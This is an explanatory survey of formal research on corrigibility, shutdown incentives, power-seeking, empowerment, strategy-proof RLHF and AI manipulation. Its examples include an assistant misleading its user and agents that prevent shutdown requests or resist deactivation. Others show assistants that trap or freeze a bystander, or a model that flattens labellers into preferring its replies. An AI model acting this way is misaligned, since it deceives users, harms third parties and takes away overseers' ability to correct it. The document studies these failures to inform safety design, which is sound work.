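The assistant also gets a full score for switch access, because that part measures whether the switch would work if the manager said no, and the assistant has only affected whether she wants to say no. Nayebi expects the caution part to block true statements that mislead people into doing something irreversible. But the manager can cancel the subscription next month, so the caution part helps here only if somebody put the office's budget on the list of quantities to protect.

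If the task score had matched what the manager wants, the assistant would have gained by telling her the price. It misleads her because its goal is wrong, and wrong goals are the main reason to want a corrigible assistant.

The caution part may also discourage correction in the ordinary sense. Nayebi suggests putting the assistant's own values and weights on the list of protected quantities, to give it a reason not to change them or get people to change them. Taken literally, this would penalise an assistant for reporting a mistake in its own weights if somebody then fixed the mistake, but not for keeping quiet. The theorem doesn't need this item and designers could leave it out, but it shows how an agent can meet a definition built around shutdown and still not welcome correction.

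### From one round to many

Theorem 1 assumes exact scores and perfect planning. Nayebi then allows for errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or breaches caution is at most C × ε, where ε combines the two errors and C is the sum of 1/Δ over the three safety margins. The margins (Δ) are the amounts by which the weights exceed the temptations, so wider margins lower the bound. In the example above, the margins are 1 for deference, 21 for truth and 0.1 for caution, which makes C about 11. A combined error of 0.01 points then allows a failure rate of up to about 11%.

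Theorem 3 extends this to many rounds. An agent that plans ahead might accept a penalty now to earn more later, so each margin has to exceed

2γ × B_max / (1 − γ)

where B_max is the most that one round can be worth, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

This requirement is far stricter than it looks. The caution margin is always smaller than α₄, because no caution penalty exceeds 1. B_max is always more than 4α₄, because caution has the smallest of the four safety weights. The condition can therefore only hold if

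α₄ > 8α₄ × γ / (1 − γ)

which means that γ has to be below 1/9. The assistant must value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. If the mildest caution penalty is 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/81. For comparison, Leike and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99.

The bound on failures also gets worse very quickly as rounds are added, because it contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/10, this factor passes a billion by the tenth round, and a smaller γ makes it larger still. A very short-sighted assistant gives late rounds almost no weight, so a tiny planning error can allow a lot of misbehaviour in them.

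Another part of Theorem 3 has the reassuring name "bounded loss of control". It uses a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter rises above λ at any point in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ close to 1 and ten rounds, this bound is about 95%. Nayebi accurately describes the probability as "strictly bounded away from 1", but few people would say that an agent with only this guarantee is under control.

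The "net human benefit" part is informative only if the assistant's expected task score, in the worst case without a safety failure, is at least B. Since B is also the highest possible task score, the assistant would have to earn the maximum every time, and the formula for the permitted error then gives zero.

Theorem 1 therefore supports the phrase "provably corrigible" within its one-round game, but Theorem 3 adds very little for the long-running agents that most people have in mind. An audit cannot completely make up for this. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent that may have been tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules, although it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

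### Obeying an order and being safe

Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023), separate obedience from safety. In Nayebi's restatement, they use three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person orders a shutdown, the system shuts down.
- Vigilance: the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect acting to be worse than stopping.
- Caution: an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

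Together, these conditions make up "shutdown instructability", which Carey and Everitt prove guarantees the person a net benefit on average. The caution condition differs from the caution part of the assistant's score.

Obedience alone guarantees much less than shutdown instructability. An obedient robot with an inattentive supervisor can keep doing harm because nobody orders it to stop. And if a surgical robot obeys an order to stop halfway through an operation, it may kill the patient. Shutdown instructability therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the machine, so the same robot can have it with one supervisor but not with another.

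Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent in the one-round game. A policy can be corrigible and still do harm on average, for example if the machine always asks permission from somebody who approves everything. A policy can also be beneficial without being corrigible, for example if the machine ignores its off switch but happens to make only good decisions. With vigilance and caution as extra assumptions, the five-part design does guarantee a benefit of at least zero in a single round.

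Nayebi treats the condition as an assumption about the person, while Hudson summarises it as a demand that the system keep the person informed enough to ask for a shutdown when it would help. The office manager satisfies Nayebi's version, since the subscription looked like a good deal given what she knew, but the assistant clearly fails Hudson's. Buyers of a system described as "shutdown instructable" should ask who is responsible for making sure that the person notices trouble.

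### Goals that accept updates

Hudson applies the word "corrigible" to goals and considers any change of goal, including shutdown. The paper gives a method for turning nearly any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. To see why a method is necessary, suppose reaching a target is worth 10 points. On the direct path, the agent receives a shutdown request half the time. It can press a button first to prevent the request, but the detour reduces its score by 1 point.

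| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there and refuses any request | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight there and accepts any request | 5 | 12 |
| Presses the button first and would refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and would accept | 9 | 11 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight there and refusing to shut down. If we make refusal impossible, its best remaining option is to press the button (9 points against 5). If we reward it enough for accepting shutdowns, it will seek them out.

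The transformation has three steps. It lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, so that a detour to prevent them is a waste. It then pays the agent immediately for each action, according to how well the original goal would fare if the agent took that action and refused any update. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting, which is 2 points in the table. In symbols, the reward for action a is

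R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses)

where s is the present state, Q is the long-run value under the original goal and δ is the bonus. The agent ignores all later rewards. As the last column shows, its best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept any request.

Hudson proves in Theorem 3.1 that the new goal meets the formal definition of "corrigible" and that, until a request arrives, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation.

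A goal can meet the definition of corrigibility even if it makes the agent refuse every update. The definition requires only that the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where requested updates never took effect. Suppose an agent never looks beyond its current action, and its goal gives one point for each refusal and nothing else. Its best action is to refuse whether or not updates would take effect, so the goal counts as corrigible. The definition rules out refusing as a means to an end, but not refusing for its own sake. Hudson's transformed goals don't have this problem, because the bonus makes accepting strictly better than refusing.

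The construction works only if preventing a request leaves the agent worse off, as Hudson acknowledges in a footnote. If the button lies on the shortest path, the agent has no reason to walk around it, and the robot that cuts a cable in its way could have a corrigible goal. Nayebi's switch-access part would penalise that robot if the robot foresaw the effect of cutting the cable.

The agent also judges every action as if it were going to refuse the update, so it gains nothing by preparing for one. It won't spend time saving its work or turning off the oven before a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong raised a similar problem with nightly shutdowns, where people would want the agent to plan its tasks so that stopping does little harm. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

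The guarantee covers only updates that arrive through channels the designers have designated. One of Hudson's experiments has two shutdown tiles, only one of which belongs to a designated channel. The agent is meant to accept a shutdown from that tile and disable the other. This is sensible protection against unauthorised people, but the agent may treat someone who tries to shut it down in an emergency as unauthorised too. Hudson also warns that whoever controls the designated channel could turn a beneficial goal into one that serves private interests.

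### Tests on grids and on language models

The same experiment shows why obedience isn't enough. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times, and the designated tile sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. With the other tile switched off in advance, the results were:

| Agent | Pressed the button to prevent requests | Accepted a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% |
| Unable to refuse | 80% | 2% |
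| With the transformed goal | 0% | 92% |

The ordinary agent mostly refused orders. The agent that couldn't refuse obeyed every order it received, but it usually prevented orders from reaching it. In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could trigger an update to their goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the ordinary agent picked about 8 pieces of supervised fruit per run and refused nearly all the updates. The agent that couldn't refuse picked only 0.3 pieces per run, because it had learned to avoid supervision. The agent with the transformed goal accepted 98% of updates.

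These small grids have a single obvious way to prevent a request, so they can't show how the method would work where there are many ways, including talking people out of making the request. Hudson also notes that even if the method works perfectly, an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and it can prevent a shutdown by accident.

The evidence is much thinner for language models. The theorems concern agents with a known goal or a known learning rule, and nobody can simply read off a language model's goal. Nayebi says the five-part design is not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs". Hudson described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, and they almost never switched off a monitor that could have shut them down. But the prompt told them not to switch it off, so this mainly shows that they followed an instruction. Hudson expects training a model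 on the transformed goal to work more reliably than describing it, and leaves that experiment for future work.

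## Power and empowerment

People worry about off switches partly because they expect agents with very different goals to all try to stay switched on and keep their options open. Turner and colleagues made this idea precise with a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. An older quantity, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next, and some researchers have built assistants to increase people's empowerment.

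### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their reward functions score single states of the world instead of whole histories, and they draw the reward function R from a probability distribution. V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s could collect if it pursued R perfectly. Then

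POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor and the average E runs over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a socket where it switches off permanently. The right path leads to room A, which connects to room B, and the robot can stay in either room or move between them. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

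Once the robot is off, it collects R(off) forever, totaling R(off)/(1 − γ). The formula then reduces to R(off), which averages 1/2. In room A, the robot's best plan is to settle in whichever room has the higher reward, so the formula reduces to the higher of two random draws, which averages 2/3. If the robot could choose among k such rooms, its POWER would be k/(k + 1).

These values depend on the distribution. If the only possible reward function gives 1 point for being off and 0 for anything else, the switched-off robot has a POWER of 1 and the robot in room A has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues mention this problem, and they address it in their theorems by comparing many distributions.

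### What "tend to" means

Three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the socket and the two rooms in six ways. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes left only if the socket gets the largest reward, which happens in two of the six assignments, and goes right in the other four.

The theorems generalise this count. Roughly, if the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. "Tend to" refers to this majority. As a result, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state they can't leave. Models often represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, when a nearby ghost is about to end the game, escaping leaves thousands of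 ways to carry on. Escaping is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

By the same reasoning, an optimal robot tends not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it would leave fewer options. Under the formal definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. The definition covers both resisting an operator and leaving a vase alone, but only the first sounds like seeking power. The word also suggests power over other people, who are not part of the formula. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

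Optimal agents also don't always seek POWER. In one small environment from the paper, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but with random rewards the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so an action that is much better for a few goals can lead to higher POWER even when the other action is better for most goals.

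### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems count reward functions, but designers don't pick reward functions at random. Suppose the robot's designers want it to switch itself off, so they give 1 point for the socket and 0 for each room. This reward function has three rearrangements. Two of them favour going right, so the theorem holds, but the designers chose the third, so the robot goes left. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but the theorems don't address how hard it is to design a reward function.

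The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If there are three sockets on the left and the model treats each as a separate final state, switching off becomes optimal for most rearrangements, because there are now three ways to end up off and only two rooms. A defender could answer that a running machine can bring about far more outcomes than one that is off. This is plausible for any detailed model of the real world, but the argument then depends on that judgement as much as on the proof.

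The largest gap is between optimal policies and trained ones. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in most real tasks see only part of their situation, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They still expect the main conclusions to carry over, because reinforcement learning aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. They also write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". A reader could easily take this as a forecast about trained systems. Turner himself later complained about this kind of confusion over words.

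Because POWER assumes optimal behaviour, it also counts a lottery ticket buyer as able to win, since some choice of ticket would win, even though the buyer doesn't know which. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a second version, which replaces V* with the value of the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal. In the appendix's example, an agent could reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can find the three easy states, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

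### Four doors

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment in 2005 without using any goals or rewards. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the state of the world some fixed number of steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose A. H measures uncertainty in bits, so I, the mutual information, is how much knowing A reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which is the most information that a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions to the later state.

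Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, labelled "library", "kitchen", "bedroom" and "garden room", and each door leads to the room on its label. If the person picks a door at random, an observer who hasn't seen the choice is uncertain among four equally likely rooms, so H(S′) = log₂ 4 = 2. An observer who knows the door also knows the room, so H(S′ | A) = 0. The person's empowerment is therefore 2 bits. If two of the doors led to the kitchen and the other two led to different rooms, empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the person ended up in a random room whichever door they chose, empowerment would be 0.

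Now somebody shuffles the labels overnight without telling the person. The four doors still lead to four different rooms, so the person's empowerment is still 2 bits. But the person can no longer choose a room, because someone who wants the library will follow the "library" label, which is on the right door after only one shuffle in four, on average.

Mutual information measures how well an observer could infer the action from the result, and any one-to-one scramble preserves that. Measuring the information between the person's wish and the room they reach has the same problem. For example, after a fixed shuffle, an observer who knows the new arrangement can still tell from the person's arrival in the kitchen that they wanted the bedroom.

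The two versions of POWER differ on this case. Suppose the person makes one choice and then stays in the room, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary POWER is 4/5 before and after the shuffle, because a perfect chooser would go to the best room regardless of the labels. The version based on what the person would actually do falls from 4/5 to 1/2, the same as choosing blindly.

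Turner and colleagues make a different objection, that empowerment can miss choices made along the way. Suppose a visitor picks one of two rooms on the first floor and then goes up to one of two rooms on the second. In one building the first choice determines the second, while in another the two choices are independent. In both buildings, the visitor can be in either of two rooms after one step, and again after two, so empowerment is 1 bit each time. But the second building allows four different routes and the first only two.

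### Helping one person at another's expense

Despite these problems, empowerment is attractive as a goal for an AI assistant, because an assistant that widens a person's options doesn't need to infer the person's goals. Systems that do infer goals often get them wrong, and even a small error can lead to harmful behaviour. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exact quantity, which is usually too hard to compute, with an easier one. The method simulates the person moving at random and measures how varied their final states are. Assistants trained to increase such measures were helpful, but the experiments mostly involved one assistant and one person.

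*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a second person. In its simulated grids, an assistant tries to empower a user while a bystander pursues their own goal. The user starts in a corner, trapped by boxes. Both people earn a reward for reaching a star, though in some grids they must touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so they don't compete for it. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

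The researchers trained assistants on four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the measure from "AvE", the number of squares the user could reach, and how evenly the user's random walks spread over those squares. They tested each measure in four example grids, where the assistant had different abilities:

| What the assistant can do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | Blocks a hallway with a box, which traps the bystander, and never pulls it back |
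| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | Helps the user less, but harms the bystander about as much |
| Move any box from a distance | Frees the user and reduces the bystander's empowerment |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | Learns to freeze the bystander, and does so more often as training goes on |

The bystander lost empowerment in every grid under all four measures. In the first grid, the bystander's reward also fell, so the loss wasn't just an artifact of how empowerment was measured. The assistant could have avoided this loss and helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. Its objective contained no term for the bystander, so blocking the hallway carried no penalty.

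Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star to make 110 variations of the first grid. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it. The walls, the boxes and the starting positions were the same in every variation, so the experiment shows that the harm doesn't depend much on what the two people want, but it can't show how often such harm would occur in other places. The researchers designed the original layouts by hand, and they say disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time. Such bottlenecks are common in homes and hospitals.

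They also prove more generally that the assistant disempowers the bystander, compared with some reference assistant, if actions that trade the bystander's empowerment for the user's take away more in total than the bystander gains in all other ways. This result does little more than add up losses and gains, so the experiments are much better evidence that a trained assistant actually chooses such actions.

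The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. The researchers add that the method would be hard to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

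Restricting the assistant's abilities worked worse. The assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less, but the bystander was hardly any better off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose only goal is to empower designated people to guide and correct them, and these models could have the same problem.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

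Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the definition. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as being in the library. The robot doesn't try to learn which goal the person has. For each possible goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, given how people with that goal really behave. The person's power in bits is

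W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2.

When the four doors are labeled correctly, the person can reach any room with certainty, so the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits, the same as their empowerment. After a random shuffle, each V(g) is 1/4, so the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and their power falls to −2 bits, reflecting a harm that empowerment does not measure.

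An exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable options. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in all. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The 2025 measure also assumes that people are cautious about the robot. When the robot predicts what a person will do, it assumes that the person expects the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments people can rely on, for example by labelling its own buttons properly. They don't claim that the assumption is realistic.

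The later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from stated requirements. For example, a goal the person can't achieve should add nothing to their power, and a person's power in two unrelated situations should add up. These and a few other requirements force the formula to be a logarithm of a sum of powers, with ζ above 1. The new version also discounts goals that take longer to achieve. The requirements allow several formulas for this discount, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

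They also prove that, under their measure, a person's power is at least as great as the person's empowerment if each goal is a single final state, ζ is 1 and the person is perfectly rational. This no longer holds for people who make mistakes, as the shuffled doors example shows.

To combine the power of several people, the 2026 paper uses

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where I is one person's power, the sum runs over everybody, and ξ sets how much weight the least powerful people get. Take ξ = 1 and return to the user and the bystander. Suppose one plan gives the user 3 bits and the bystander none, while another gives them 1 bit each. Adding up their power favours the first plan, by 3 to 2. Under the new formula the first plan scores −log₂(⅛ + 1), or about −0.17, and the second scores −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. The first plan would still score below 0 if it gave the user a thousand bits, so no gain for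 the user could justify it. The plain sum that Yang and colleagues tested has no such limit, although it happened to protect the bystander in their grids.

These repairs add inputs to the measure that somebody has to get right. The −2 bits for the shuffled doors depends on the robot's model including the person's trust in the labels. If the model wrongly assumes that people always know where each door leads, the person's power stays at 2 bits, just like their empowerment. Somebody also has to list the possible goals. The 2026 requirements include counting all goals alike, so a choice among four shades of paint adds as much power as a choice among four careers.

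Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot with their objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. In their 2026 paper, they support this by analysing simplified situations, and they leave larger-scale estimates and experiments to a companion paper. They also have the robot maximise the measure only "softly", favouring better actions without always taking the best one, to reduce the risk from optimising an imperfect measure too strongly.

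The formula also counts every goal a person might have, regardless of which one they actually have. If a robot persuades someone to want to go to the kitchen instead of the library, and both rooms are as easy to reach as before, that person's measured power stays the same.

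## Two formal meanings of manipulation

If a robot talked someone out of going to the library because this suited the robot, most people would call it manipulation. The word also has two formal meanings, which are largely unrelated. In the theory of collective choice, which studies rules for combining people's preferences into one decision, a person manipulates a rule by lying about what they want. In research on AI systems, a system manipulates a person by improperly influencing their mind.

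### Gaining by a false ballot

A voting rule is manipulable if, in at least one possible election, some voter would get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. If there is no such election, the rule is strategy-proof.

In a Borda count with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. In this example, alphabetical order breaks ties, three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If everybody votes honestly, B beats A by 7 points to 6. But if one of A's supporters swaps B and C on the ballot, B loses a point and A wins the tie.

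| How people vote | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of A's supporters swaps B and C | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| All three of A's supporters swap B and C | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| All three swap, and the other two voters put C first | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The Borda count is therefore manipulable, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that nearly every other voting rule is too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for rules that let voters rank the candidates in any order and pick one winner. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it always elects one particular voter's favourite or only ever chooses between two particular candidates.

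These two exceptions can be strategy-proof. A dictator gets whatever they ask for, so they have no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot affects the result. In a majority vote between two candidates, a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. But any rule that has no dictator and could elect any of three or more candidates is manipulable.

### How much does a manipulable rule get manipulated?

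A voting rule is manipulable under this definition if lying helps a voter in even one possible election, however rare such elections are. If the example had ten times as many voters of each kind, B would win by 70 points to 60. One dishonest voter could not change the result, and ten of A's thirty supporters would have to swap B and C together. The Borda count is still manipulable, because the small election is still possible.

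The definition also ignores how hard it is to find a lie that works. The voter in the example has to know that B is ahead by a single point. And if all three of A's supporters swap B and C, the other two voters can respond by putting C first (the last row of the table), which elects the candidate A's supporters like least.

The definition also doesn't cover whether people actually misreport. In the United States, a central programme uses ranked lists to assign medical graduates to hospital training posts. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites simulations in which an applicant could gain by misreporting in only about one in 10,000 cases. The programme prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order, but 17% of applicants in one survey said they had submitted an untruthful list. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23% of medical students who had recently applied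 through the programme misreported.

This rule is manipulable under the definition, but that label doesn't show how many people could gain by manipulating it or how many misreported. Hardly anyone could gain, yet a sizeable minority misreported anyway, which presumably made them worse off if it made any difference.

### Strategy-proof rules and untruthful people

A mechanism is strategy-proof if people can't gain by lying. They may still lie if they don't realise this, so the property doesn't guarantee the truth-telling that its name suggests.

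Graduate admissions in psychology in Israel were mostly decentralised until 2014. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2017) describe in *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* how they replaced this process with a central match meant to be strategy-proof for applicants. Matches of this kind use deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies to the programme at the top of their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply.

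Because every acceptance is provisional, applying to a long shot first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere. If rejected, they can still displace a weaker applicant from their second choice. But *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures*, by the same three economists, presents direct evidence that applicants misrepresented their preferences in a high-stakes match of this kind.

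Researchers usually can't see people's true preferences, so they have difficulty proving that a ranked list is false. Scholarships make some false lists easier to identify. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, some students in strategy-proof matches rank a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, which is hard to explain as a sincere preference. *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), a post on a market design blog, suggests that the Israeli applicants may have been confused.

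The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter property that accounts for confusion. A rule is "obviously strategy-proof" if, whenever a person has to choose, the worst result they could get by sticking to the truth is at least as good as the best they could get by departing from it.

Li tested whether this matters by giving groups of four students four money prizes to divide. Each student had a priority score. In one version, all four students ranked the prizes at the same time, and a computer then went through the students in order of priority, giving each the available prize they had ranked highest. In the other version, the students picked prizes one at a time, in the same order.

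Both versions are strategy-proof, but only the one in which players take turns is obviously strategy-proof. In the version with lists, a player who submits an honest list might get the third-best prize, while a player who lists the second-best prize first might get that prize. These two results can't both happen if the other players act the same way, but a player has to think through the cases to see that.

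The prizes were money, worth the same to every player, so nobody had a sincere reason to rank a smaller prize above a larger one. Still, 29% of the lists contained errors, most often because the player put the second-best prize first. In 36% of games with lists and 7% of games with turns, the prizes went to different people than they would have if everyone had been truthful. Li later repeated the comparison with 404 new participants, who each played once for prizes twelve times as large. Those percentages were then 40% and 8%, and players who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

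The same experiment compared two kinds of auction. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the prize is worth to you is always best, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. The best strategy is to drop out once the price reaches what the prize is worth to you, and this strategy is obvious in Li's sense. Truthful bidders would produce the same price in both auctions. After five rounds of practice, prices in the second-price auctions still differed from the truthful price by $4.99 on average, compared with $1.77 in the ascending ones. These errors were large, since a winner could expect to make only about $4 from truthful bidding.

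In a later laboratory experiment on rationing, an obviously strategy-proof procedure did no better than asking people directly how much they wanted. Giving people provisional feedback while they were deciding what to report helped a great deal. *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch) also finds that how feedback is presented strongly affects how well people learn.

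Explaining how the rule works doesn't ensure truthful reports either. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) reports an experiment in which many people learned to work out the results of deferred acceptance correctly without understanding that they couldn't gain by misreporting. A different description of the rule conveyed that point much better, but changed behaviour only slightly on average. People whose understanding passed a certain threshold reported truthfully at very high rates. This suggests that people report truthfully under a strategy-proof rule mainly when they understand why it is strategy-proof.

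### Strategy-proof feedback for AI systems

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People called labellers compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. If the labellers disagree, each has a reason to exaggerate. According to earlier work the paper cites, standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by a Borda count, so a labeller may be able to gain as the voter did by swapping B and C.

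In the paper's model, each labeller scores a reply by adding up its features, such as brevity or warmth, with personal weights. If the labeller scores two replies r₁ and r₂, they prefer the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A dishonest labeller makes comparisons using false weights instead of their true ones. A training method is strategy-proof if no labeller can expect to get a model they like better by doing this, whatever the other labellers do.

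Existing methods fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, there are two labellers and two possible replies, each with two features, which we can call brevity and warmth:

| | Reply a | Reply b |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | ½ | ¾ |
| Warmth | ½ | 0 |

The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, reply a has a total score of 1 and reply b has ¾, so the model learns to give reply a. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Their score for reply a drops to ½ − ½ = 0, which lowers its total to ½. Reply b stays at ¾, so the model learns to give reply b instead. By the labellers' true preferences, the first labeller's score rises from ½ to ¾ and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

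Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategy-proof method can produce a model whose average score from the labellers is only 1/k of the best possible. With five labellers, the worst case is a fifth of the best possible score, and collecting more data doesn't improve it. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategy-proof method must behave either like a dictatorship, which may leave everyone but the dictator with nothing, or like a choice between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

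Their way around this result is to add an assumption and accept an approximate guarantee. The method estimates each labeller's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. It allows for errors in the estimates by planning for the worst weights that are consistent with the data. With high probability, a labeller can then gain at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by misreporting, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. κ is larger if the labeller's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour less well. To halve the bound, each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons.

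The extra assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently, for example by being as brief and as warm as possible at the same time. If we ignore errors in the estimates, the method then amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. If most labellers like warmth, its median weight is positive and the model becomes as warm as it can. Otherwise, the model becomes as cold as it can. Votes between two options are an exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and this explains why labellers lose nothing by being honest. But the two replies in the example don't meet the assumption, because the briefer one is also colder. Many real features, such as brevity and thoroughness, conflict in the same way.

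A majority vote also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three labellers give warmth a weight of −0.1 and two give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 but the average is 0.34. The method makes the model cold, which pleases three people slightly and bothers two people a lot. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average score with enough labellers and data, but the proof relies on the median approaching the average, which wouldn't happen in a larger group split in the same proportions.

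Even an exactly strategy-proof method would guarantee less than a developer might hope. The medical graduates' behaviour suggests that some labellers would misreport their preferences even with nothing to gain. The method also gives labellers with bad intentions no reason to hide what they want, so someone who wants the model to spread a conspiracy theory does best by honestly reporting that they prefer the replies that spread it.

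The guarantee also does not protect labellers from the model. If a model flatters someone into preferring its replies, that person reports their new preference truthfully. The model may well have manipulated the labeller in the second sense, even though nobody has manipulated the training method in the first.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers don't agree on what it means for one person to manipulate another. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review the existing definitions and find that they differ on four questions:

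- **Incentive:** does the system get more reward in training if it changes the person?
- **Intent:** does it behave as though it had planned the change to serve some objective?
- **Covertness:** is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** does the change leave the person worse off?

None of the four is easy to include in a definition. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since an untrained system could in principle produce perfectly manipulative output by chance.

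Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Under one proposal that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. To check this, researchers need to know what the system foresees, but a language model has no separate list of predictions for them to read.

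Leaving intent out of the definition also causes problems. Suppose a system trying random replies during training happens on a harmful trick that the user doesn't notice. The trick earns reward, so incentive, covertness and harm are all present. It would still be odd to call the system manipulative if it did this only once.

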